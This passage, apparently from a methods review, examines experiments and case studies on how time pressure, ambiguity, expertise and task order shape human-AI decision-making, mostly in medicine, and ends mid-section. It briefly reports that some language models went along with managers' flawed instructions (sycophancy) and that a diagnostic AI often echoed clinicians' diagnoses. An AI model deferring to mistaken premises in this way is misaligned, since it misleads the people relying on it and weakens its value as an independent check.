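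*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied how long people had for a first look and for the final decision. The effect of time for the first look depended on the task, but people followed the AI's suggestions less often when they had less time for the final decision. Researchers usually expect time pressure to have the opposite effect. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It then tests a new measure of reliance by checking that programmers given one hour score higher than programmers given four. A measure chosen because it passes that check can't provide independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

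In a hospital experiment, doctors could give a first diagnosis, see the AI's diagnosis and then make a final one. Researchers would randomly assign a time limit to the first diagnosis, the review, both or neither, and compare how doctors rely on the AI in each condition. If rushing the review makes doctors stick to their first answer, they should less often replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one and more often keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI's is correct.

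Each doctor should probably work either with time pressure or without it, not both. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), 159 people solved logic puzzles about treating sick aliens in alternating timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Once people had worked with a timer, their behaviour changed little when it was removed, so the later untimed blocks no longer showed how unhurried people behave. In a second experiment, 316 people worked either with a timer throughout or without one. With the timer, people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were faster and over-relied on it more than people in the other arrangements. This pattern did not appear without the timer.

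*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) directly tested whether time pressure changes the effect of order. Its 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents, some unreliable or one-sided, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, because people in a pilot took about 20 without a limit. They could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, made-up claims and repetition.

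| Time available | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI first scored 1.94 points higher than those who had it last, but with 30 minutes they scored 1.26 points lower. The interaction is 3.20 points, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.86, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, having the AI from the start impaired performance when there was enough time. The essay scores show only a trend in that direction, since no two of the four scores at 30 minutes differed significantly. However, with 30 minutes, people who had the AI throughout recalled significantly less of the documents than people who never had it.

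The time limit also changed how long people could use the AI. Those who got it for the last third of the 10-minute task had only 3 minutes and 20 seconds with it, and 38% of them reported that they couldn't use it effectively. The low score of 1.86 may therefore reflect too little time with the AI, rather than any disadvantage of thinking first. Giving everyone five minutes with the AI and varying only how long they work without it would separate the two explanations.

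### Ambiguous cases and tolerance of ambiguity

Ambiguity can vary with the case or with the person judging it. To test the effect of ambiguity in the case, researchers can write two versions of a patient file with the same confirmed diagnosis, one in which the scan and the blood test agree and one in which they conflict, and randomly assign which one each clinician sees. They should also run the AI alone on both versions. If conflicting evidence makes the AI less accurate, people may gain less from it because its advice is worse, even if they use the advice in the same way.

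*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four language models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 30 ambiguous management scenarios. The models looked for ambiguities, such as a vague objective or a missing constraint, and human experts then clarified them. An automated grader, which the researchers had checked against human judgment, scored the models' advice before and after the clarifications.

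Clarification improved the advice on strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and the largest gain was in keeping to the constraints. A model can more easily respect a budget limit once someone has stated it, so the experiment both reduced ambiguity and added information. The models also differed in sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken premise. Some challenged a manager's flawed instructions and others complied. This matters for human-first work because a model that never objects treats a strong manager's instructions and a weak manager's instructions the same way.

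Because the study scores the models' advice, it cannot show whether managers decide better with that advice, or whether managers who are comfortable with ambiguity use it differently. Testing the second possibility requires a measure of ambiguity tolerance. Researchers can use the 29-item Tolerance of Ambiguity in Medical Students and Doctors scale (TAMSAD) for doctors and the 13-item Multiple Stimulus Types Ambiguity Tolerance scale (MSTAT-II), a general-purpose questionnaire, for managers. Both have published reliabilities of about 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error in the scores.

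Random error in the scale used to measure tolerance of ambiguity makes an interaction harder to detect. The required sample grows in proportion to 1 ÷ reliability, so a reliability of 0.8 adds 25% and a reliability of 0.5 doubles it. Many researchers split people at the median into "tolerant" and "intolerant" groups, which discards information. If the scores follow a bell curve, the split increases the required sample by about a further 57%. Keeping the full score avoids this increase.

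A more natural hypothesis is that tolerance matters mainly when the case is ambiguous. The test is whether the interaction between tolerance and AI advice differs between clear and ambiguous cases. With eight equal groups, the standard error of that difference is four times that of the main effect, so detecting even a difference as large as the main effect with the same power would require sixteen times the sample.

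### Experience and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how experience changes the response to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

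| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The interaction between the least and most experienced groups is 59.9 − 36.8, or 23.1 points. The three groups perform almost equally well when the AI's advice is good, so researchers who test an AI that is nearly always right could easily conclude that experience doesn't matter. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, these figures give an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced and 71% for the very experienced. At an error rate of 5%, the gap would shrink from almost 10 points to about 4 if people responded to each wrong suggestion the same way. They might not, since people may check a more reliable system less often.

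The groups average only nine radiologists each, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. The comparison between right and wrong suggestions also lacks a baseline of radiologists working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors made after wrong suggestions would have happened anyway.

In the pathology experiment, too, more experienced people relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, although only two of the 28 experts were on the lowest step. Relying less on the AI helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right, which may be why Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI overall. A trial of expertise should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

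A test of expertise also needs enough people at both ends of the scale. If only 10% of the doctors are experts, estimating the interaction takes about 2.8 times as many doctors as an even split would. If all the doctors are at one end, the interaction can't be estimated at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, still reasoned less accurately when the AI's suggestions contained errors. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

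### What the search model implies about the moderators

Sen and Jakkaraju's model does not include time pressure, ambiguity or years of experience. The predictions below are inferences from it, so a study that contradicts one could mean that the inference is wrong rather than the model.

Sen and Jakkaraju argue that people give more weight to recent results as their mental load rises. If time pressure adds to that load, a rushed person who goes second should make less use of the AI's output, which favours the human-first order. But a rushed person who goes first may hand over worse work, which favours having the AI explore on its own. The prediction therefore depends on which stage is rushed. The essay experiment, in which people short of time did better with the AI first, is consistent with the idea that rushing makes the first stage worse. This is weak evidence because the participants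 were not experts and always wrote the final version themselves.

The equations don't support this argument. With fair random starts and no ties, the average payoff is 0.5 in either order, however heavily the person weights recent results.

One could represent an ambiguous task by letting the agents sometimes misread a success as a failure, or the reverse. Equal weights average out such mistakes better than weights that favour recent results, though with a memory of five results, the person's weighting still filters noise about as well as an equal average of four. Ambiguity should therefore slightly favour letting the AI build on the person's results. Nothing in the agents corresponds to a person's tolerance of ambiguity, because they never delay a decision to wait for more information.

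The model implies that the advantage of going first grows with a person's skill, but Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest a reason to expect the opposite. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave the right answer in 45.5% of cases, more than twice the rate of inexperienced ones. In the model, someone who receives only failures from the AI can only continue them, however skilled they are. If real experts can correct the AI when they go second, they have less to lose from the AI-first order than novices do. Randomly assigning experts and novices to the two orders, with some of the AI's answers wrong, would show which group gains more from going first.

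## Using case studies and records of deployed systems

If an experiment finds that experts gain nothing from working before the AI does, the scores alone would not show why. The AI may have repeated the experts' mistakes, or the experts may have glanced at its output and ignored it, in which case the collaboration the theory describes never took place. Case studies can show how people reached their decisions, and records of a deployed system can show how often people use it as the theory assumes.

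### Choosing cases that could prove a theory wrong

Researchers who use case studies to explain an outcome need at least one case that turned out differently, preferably one that otherwise resembles the rest. A hospital that wants to know why doctors adopt AI might study only its three most enthusiastic departments. If the heads of all three were keen on it, the hospital might credit leadership, but the heads of departments that gave up on the AI may have been keen too.

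*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of one US teaching hospital, with ten months of observation. In every department, the radiologists made a first judgment and then viewed an AI tool's result. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and produced answers without explanations. The AI result differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases observed, but only the radiologists in the lung department regularly took the AI results into account.

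| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Children's bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Images to check it against | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone-age readings a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
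| Use of the AI's result | Regular | Mostly ignored | Rare |

The departments shared a hospital, a profession and an order of work, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Lebovitz and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, and that senior and junior radiologists used it similarly. They suggest three other influences: whether the AI reduces doubt, how much time people have, and how much other evidence they can check. Three departments are too few to separate the effects of these influences.

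Studying a fourth department could help test whether time pressure stops radiologists from checking the AI's results. If it does, breast radiologists with ten minutes per patient should check them and lung radiologists with three minutes should not, so either department could contradict the explanation. Another busy breast department that ignored its AI would add little.

The same reasoning applies to Sen and Jakkaraju's prediction about order. A fair first case would be one in which an expert with an excellent record works first, then hands the work to an AI that can build on it. Methodologists call this a *most-likely case*, because the theory should hold there if it holds anywhere. If having the expert go first made no difference even there, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

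The lung radiologists said that checking the AI's results made them more confident, but nobody measured whether their diagnoses became more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues' term "engaged augmentation" refers to how people used the AI and is not evidence that they performed better.

### Tracing a decision step by step

In *process tracing*, researchers write down the steps by which a theory says an outcome comes about, then look for evidence of each step in a single case. For an expert followed by an AI, the steps might be:

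| Step the theory requires | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert judges before seeing the AI's answer | Time stamps, notes, interviews | The expert opened the AI's answer first |
| The AI receives the expert's judgment | The AI's stored input | The AI received only the patient's file |
| The AI keeps what is right and improves on the rest | The AI's answers with and without the expert's judgment | The two answers are equally good, or the AI drops correct findings |
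| The improvement survives in the final decision | Drafts and the signed report | Someone restored the earlier version |

The second step was missing at the teaching hospital because the tools' input was the scan, not the radiologist's judgment, so the case can't show how well an AI builds on expert work. It does bear on another of the model's assumptions, that a person who receives the AI's results will build on them, because the breast radiologists mostly didn't.

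One lung case shows how to weigh evidence about a cause. The AI marked three spots that the radiologist had not flagged. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Perhaps the AI changed his mind, or perhaps he would have found the two spots on any second look. Both were where the AI had pointed, although a second look could have turned up new findings anywhere in the lungs. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of this pattern at 80% if the AI prompted the additions and 10% if a second look did (both numbers are invented). The evidence then multiplies the odds that the AI, rather than a second look, was the cause by eight (80 ÷ 10).

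The order of events is weaker evidence. If the radiologist had added the spots before opening the AI's result, the AI could not have been responsible. Finding that he opened the result first rules out very little, because he would also have added the spots after that if he had simply taken a second look.

If a theory predicts an event and the records don't mention it, that counts against the theory only if someone would have recorded the event. For example, if a board never minutes its disputes, a takeover file that doesn't mention a dispute over the AI's valuation is little evidence that there was none. Researchers should write down what would count against the theory before the interviews, because afterwards they can interpret almost any account to fit it.

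### A risk score that clinicians ignored

A case study can also reveal something a theory leaves out. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed five physicians and a nurse from one hospital about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Diagnosing sepsis involves forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. All six clinicians ignored the hospital's AI, which supported only the last stage by calculating a risk score and alerting staff when the score passed a threshold.

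An emergency physician said that relying on the sepsis score would put her team three to four hours behind. Two participants described alerts that arrived just after a clinician had recorded the diagnosis and begun ordering tests and antibiotics. If the score draws on those orders, it partly reflects the clinician's judgment, and comparing alerts with final diagnoses would overstate what the AI adds. Clinicians also complained of false alarms and did not know what to do when a score was high. They wanted help earlier, such as a prompt to consider sepsis or advice on which laboratory tests to order.

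Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI's main fault was its focus on the final decision. The interviews also support a simpler explanation, that the score was late and often wrong. Three of the six clinicians asked for an earlier prediction, which would still be a risk score. A hospital with a prompt and accurate score would be a good next case. If clinicians there used it, the stage of reasoning that the AI supports would matter less than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

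They then built a prototype, SepsisLab, which predicts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and recommends the tests that would most reduce its uncertainty. They measured its accuracy on past records by the chance that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without it. This was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results it selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

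The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten patients' records and liked it, but their complaints had shaped its design, and nobody measured whether it improved their diagnoses. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to see either the risk score or the recommended tests, both from the same model, and compare how soon they correctly identify sepsis. None of the three theories of human-AI work predicts the result, because they cover who goes first and how to combine the work, but not when during a diagnosis help is most useful.

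### Which events to log

Logs cover far more cases than six interviews can, but they are misleading if they record the wrong actions. The hospital using the sepsis score required nurses to acknowledge alerts, so its log would show many responses even though clinicians said they ignored the score. At the teaching hospital, radiologists in all three departments displayed the AI's results, so counting views would have made the breast department look as engaged with the AI as the lung department.

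| Event | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Its content and time, before the AI's answer appears | Gives the person's unaided score and the first digit of the reliance pattern |
| AI output | The answer, the input and the software version | Gives the AI-alone baseline and reveals updates |
| Viewing | When the person opened and closed the answer | Confirms the order of work and separates unread advice from rejected advice |
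| Edits | Each change and its time | Shows what the person reused |
| Final decision | Its content, time and author | Shows whether the person kept or changed the first judgment |
| Outcome | A later finding that does not rely on the AI | Separates accuracy from agreement |

The outcome is the hardest to obtain, and researchers often use agreement between the person and the AI instead. As in the virtual primary care visits, high agreement may mean only that people followed the AI. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the AI was wrong, either. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI extracted measures of hospital quality from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements with human reviewers. Independent experts should therefore judge a sample of cases, including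 some on which the person and the AI agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

### Running the AI silently first

In *silent deployment*, the AI runs on live cases but nobody involved in the decision sees its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that did this for six months. Its AI predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared the stored predictions with how long the patients stayed.

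If the hospital also records the clinicians' decisions, it can score the person alone and the AI alone on the same cases. For the ten files at the start, the person would have scored six and the AI eight. Comparing their answers case by case also shows whether synergy is possible.

This baseline assumes that the AI's output stays hidden, that the AI receives the same information as it will in live use, and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. It also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the opinion the AI is being compared with. *The silent trial* evaluated an AI that predicts obstructed kidneys and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. Since surgeons' judgment and patients' preferences affect who has surgery, a score based on this outcome partly measures agreement with surgeons. A similar problem can arise when only some decisions reveal an outcome (selective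 labels).

A silent period can't show how people will respond to the AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, for example, that a silent period cannot directly show that the AI reduces workload. There is also no standard way to run a silent period. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review of silent trials found huge variation in how they were run and what they measured.

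Once clinicians act on the warnings, the AI's accuracy may appear to fall because they prevent some of the deterioration it predicts. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients the AI flags during the silent period deteriorate. In live use, doctors treat flagged patients early and halve that number to 20. The share of warnings that seem correct falls from 40% to 20%, although the AI is as accurate as before. Poursoltan and colleagues warn against mistaking this kind of feedback for a decline in the model's performance.

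### Comparing departments that start at different times

Few hospitals introduce a system everywhere on the same day. The delay lets researchers compare departments that have started with others that have not. The simplest method is *difference-in-differences*:

effect = change in the department that started − change in the department that had not

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of correct diagnoses in three departments.

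| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A, AI from April | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Department B, AI from July | 64 | 67 | 72 |
| Department C, no AI yet | 60 | 63 | 63 |

Between the first two quarters, accuracy rose by 8 points in A and by 3 points in B, which did not yet have the AI. The estimated effect of the AI is the difference, 5 points. The departments can start at different levels of accuracy because the method compares changes.

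The estimate relies on the *parallel trends* assumption, which here means that A would also have risen by 3 points without the AI. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the departments' figures changed by similar amounts before any of them started using the AI. B and C both rose by 3 points while neither had the AI, which suggests that those two follow similar trends, but checking A would require figures from before January.

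The assumption often fails because managers choose who goes first. If A received the AI after an unusually bad winter, it would probably have improved anyway. Assigning start dates at random addresses this problem and turns the rollout into a stepped wedge trial. The method also assumes that staff in B did not learn from A's AI or change their habits because they expected to get their own, and that the AI did not change how doctors record diagnoses.

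With 400 cases per figure, the 5-point effect has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. More cases would reduce that error, but the researchers need more departments to rule out a separate cause, such as a new consultant in department A.

Staggered starts can also mislead researchers who compare a department that has just started using the AI with one that started earlier. When B starts in July, its accuracy rises by 5 points while C's stays level, so the effect in B is 5 points. If the researchers compared B with A instead, they would subtract A's rise of 4 points and find an effect of only 1. But A was still improving because its staff were getting better at using the AI, and its total gain relative to C had reached 9 points. A standard regression that pools all departments and quarters can include such comparisons. Researchers should therefore compare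 each new starter only with departments that have not yet started.

All of this estimates the effect of having AI. To test whether it matters when doctors see the AI's answer, the hospital could first show it at the start of every case in every department, then switch departments one by one to an interface that shows it only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis.

### Where the logs mislead

Doctors often choose when to consult an AI, and they may consult it mainly on hard cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors get 90% of easy cases right with or without the AI, and that the AI raises their accuracy on hard cases from 50% to 60%. They consult it on 80 of 100 hard cases and 20 of 100 easy ones. They are then right on 66% of the cases where they consulted it and 82% of the rest. Comparing these two rates in the log would suggest that the AI lowered accuracy by 16 points,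 even though it improved accuracy on hard cases and made no difference on easy ones. Comparing periods or departments with and without access avoids this problem because it counts every case, whether or not doctors consulted the AI.

Software may also change during a study. The tools at the teaching hospital stayed the same because US rules did not let an approved clinical AI change without further approval. A hospital that uses a general chatbot may have no such guarantee. In the invented rollout, an update in July could have caused A's extra 4 points, which the researchers would then mistake for the effect of practice. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases would reveal the change, as in a trial, but readers can match results to a software version only if the study reports it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers AI for eye images, found that only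 35 of 131 studies reported the version.

The most serious gap in the records is usually the doctor's first judgment, made before seeing the AI's answer. Radiologists may form it in their heads and record only the final report, so no one can tell whether they followed the AI or agreed with it from the start. Lebovitz and colleagues could often hear the first judgment because the radiologists were explaining their reasoning to trainees. A hospital can require doctors to enter a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, but this takes time and may change how they think. Requiring it for a random sample of cases would limit the burden and show whether the requirement changes final decisions.

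### Checking where company data come from

These methods work only if the records are real. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described the introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at an unnamed US materials company. He claimed that scientists with the AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The paper was soon cited in testimony to Congress.

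MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. MIT did not publish its review, citing privacy law. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, report that Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M, two of the few firms that might have fitted the description, said they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Researchers should not count the paper as evidence on either side.

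One early doubt came from knowledge of the industry rather than a statistical test. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wondered which American company could employ so many materials scientists, and why it would keep such a valuable tool secret. He emailed two MIT professors in January 2025, and they began to investigate. The drafts also contained clues. Dugan and Lahart found that between the April and September 2024 drafts, the number of teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation attributed to the AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%.

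A company may have good reasons to stay anonymous in print, but someone other than the author should know its name and confirm with it that the study took place. That person should find the company's contact details without relying on the author. When Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com, the UN agency handling it found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. Messages sent from it could have appeared to come from Corning. Whoever contacts the company should also confirm the data agreement with its lawyers and the ethics approval with the board that issued it. A second researcher should then get the raw records directly from the company and reproduce the basic counts, such as the number of teams.

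## Clinical diagnosis: controlled experiments on the order and form of collaboration

A trial that Everett and colleagues published in March 2026 is the closest test so far of whether the person or the AI should go first. In the trial, 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator in diagnosis.

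In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the second-opinion arm, 43 physicians first answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's opinion, and revised or kept their answers. The system could also show where the physician's and the AI's analyses agreed and differed, with comments on each diagnosis, automatically in the second-opinion arm and on request in the AI-first arm. Physicians made the final decision in both arms, so neither arm reproduces Sen and Jakkaraju's sequence, in which the AI finishes the work.

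| | Physicians' first answers, without AI | AI as second opinion | AI first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 19-point rubric | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Responses graded | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |

The AI-first physicians scored 3.0 points higher than those who got a second opinion, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher on the part of the rubric covering the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

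### What it would take to detect a three-point gap

The interval shows how large a trial the question needs. It is 9.35 points wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the standard error must be no more than 3 ÷ 2.80, or 1.07 points. The required sample grows with the square of the ratio:

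(2.39 ÷ 1.07)² ≈ 5

The trial would therefore have needed about 350 physicians instead of 70. Everett and colleagues had planned it to detect a gap of 10 points. Even so, the interval shows that letting the physician answer first is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 2 points with this system and these cases.

A sample five times as large may still be too small, because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people. People in the same session watched the same demonstration and may have come from the same hospital. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center supplied 56% of the participants in the AI-first arm and 35% of those in the other arm. The analysis allowed for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so the correct interval is probably somewhat wider. The uneven split of 27 and 43 matters less, because an even split would have reduced the standard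 error by less than 3%.

The 8.9-point lead is also less secure than its p-value of 0.026 suggests. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and Everett and colleagues compared the sections of the rubric with t-tests, which treat every case as independent, although each physician completed 3.6 cases on average. A correlation of 0.11 between one physician's cases would give a design effect of about 1.29, enough to raise the p-value to 0.05. That correlation is plausible, since Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, assumed values between 0.05 and 0.15 when planning the earlier trial that used the same six cases.

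A hospital choosing between the orders would still have some reason to prefer AI-first with this system. The estimates favour it on both measures, and it took less time (631 seconds per case against 688), although that difference was not significant either.

### Where the baselines come from

The trial had no separate group working without AI. The score of 75% comes from the first answers in the second-opinion arm, so the same physicians produced both the 75% and the 82%. Some of their improvement may come from looking at the case again. They also knew that an AI opinion was coming, which may have affected how hard they tried the first time. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment that includes a group without AI. Physicians get AI advice after a first diagnosis, alongside the case, or not at all.

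The second-opinion arm has the advantage of recording what changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13, on a scale of four points per case. Despite this net gain, about one case in twelve got worse after the physician consulted the AI.

The paper's abstract gives the AI-alone score as 90%, but its results section gives 87%. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably compares the AI's median with the physicians' averages. By average score, the AI alone (87%) did slightly better than either group of physicians working with it, so there is no sign of synergy. The comparison may understate what the AI could do, because the system suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

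Everett and colleagues attribute the gains in their trial to the design of the collaboration, because the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found little benefit. In that trial, run in late 2023, access to ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Comparing the two trials is tempting because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both, as did physicians without it.

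But the evidence that the two results differ is weak. The gain from a second opinion, 6.8 points, exceeds the earlier 2 points by 4.8, with a standard error of about 3.4. For the AI-first arm, the difference is 7.9 points with a standard error of 4.0, which is on the edge of significance. The physicians also differed, since only 12% of those who received GPT-4 in 2023 used such tools at least weekly, compared with 39% in the later trial. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient management cases by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. A different task may therefore be enough to produce a gain of that size.

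### Clinicians who anchor on the AI

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to whatever one sees first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI's diagnoses are more persuasive when physicians see them before forming their own view. If so, showing the AI's diagnoses first should help when the AI is better than the physician, as it was in this trial, and hurt when the AI is worse. The trial did not measure this directly, but a study of animal X-rays did.

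Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts together with the image, and the other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the verdicts. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The groups were small, so the comparison is imprecise, but the way the AI flagged findings allowed a better test.

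The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. A finding at 61% should look much like one at 59%, so a jump in the radiologists' answers at that point suggests the flag influenced them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags immediately and 11 for those who saw them later. The second group almost never changed an answer after seeing the AI, so most of their 11 points probably reflects something other than the flags. Subtracting the 11 points from the 24 leaves roughly 13 as the effect of showing the flag early.

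Anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The figures below cover the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging by the published standard errors, either difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI shown at once, 90% with it shown later and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are less impressive than they sound because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The share of reported findings that were real is more informative. It was 42% with the AI shown at once, 39% with it shown later and 52% for the AI alone.

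The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. By contrast, in Everett and colleagues' second-opinion arm, all 14 physicians who only pasted in the case and their answers changed something after reading the AI's response. Physicians in that arm had to decide explicitly whether to revise, and they had a handful of answers to reconsider per case, compared with the radiologists' 33.

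A study of human patients suggests the opposite of what Fogliato and colleagues found. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested an AI called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again with the AI's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. PULSE's first choice was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results among the physicians in each group, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

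| | AI after the physician's own diagnosis | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the physician's first choice | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| AI errors that the physician got right (of 35) | 0–3 | 3–14 |
| Correct AI answers that the physician got wrong (of 47) | 4–10 | 6–20 |

Here the physicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer ended up agreeing with the AI more. They adopted most of its correct answers, but none of them correctly diagnosed more than three of the 35 cases it got wrong. Physicians who had the AI from the start disagreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The groups were small and differed in seniority, so this is weak evidence that the order caused the difference. The best physician with AI help beat PULSE by four cases, but the best of eleven people could easily do that by chance.

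Together with the X-ray study, this study undermines the simple rule that answering first protects a clinician's independence. The veterinary radiologists had to reopen a finished checklist to change their answers, and rarely did, whereas the junior specialists diagnosed every case a second time with the AI's answer in front of them. The steps clinicians must take after seeing the advice may matter as much as when they see it.

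### An AI that anchors on the clinician

In the second kind of anchoring, the person's answer influences the AI's. In the matched cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Its recommended next steps matched the clinician's completely 52% of the time, compared with 24%.

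With 29 cases on each side, the gap in diagnoses is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain how far the gap generalises, because the researchers looked for it only after the facilitator noticed the pattern in the transcripts, the sample came from two of the six cases, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched.

This finding both supports and weakens the claim that AI should follow an expert. An AI that repeats a strong clinician's diagnoses preserves a good start, as Sen and Jakkaraju's argument requires. But it may preserve a bad start just as readily, and it becomes less useful as a separate check.

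The overlap figures don't show how often a wrong answer from the clinician pushes the right one off the AI's list. The AI listed five diagnoses and the clinician three, so the AI could repeat all three and still add two of its own. Everett and colleagues could measure this by grading the AI's responses in the second-opinion arm and comparing them with its responses to the same cases in the other arm. If the AI loses correct diagnoses mainly after weak first answers, that would support the advice to let experts go first. If it loses them after strong answers too, it would be better to hide the clinician's answer until the AI has finished.

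The trial also does not show whether experts benefit more than others from going first. Adjusting for the physicians' level of training made no difference, but this does not test whether the effect of order varies with training. The AI-first physicians never answered without AI, so they have no unaided scores that could identify the strongest among them. On average, the physicians also scored lower than the AI, at 75% against 87%. A test of the prediction would need clinicians who had done at least as well as the AI on similar earlier cases.

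### One recommendation or several options

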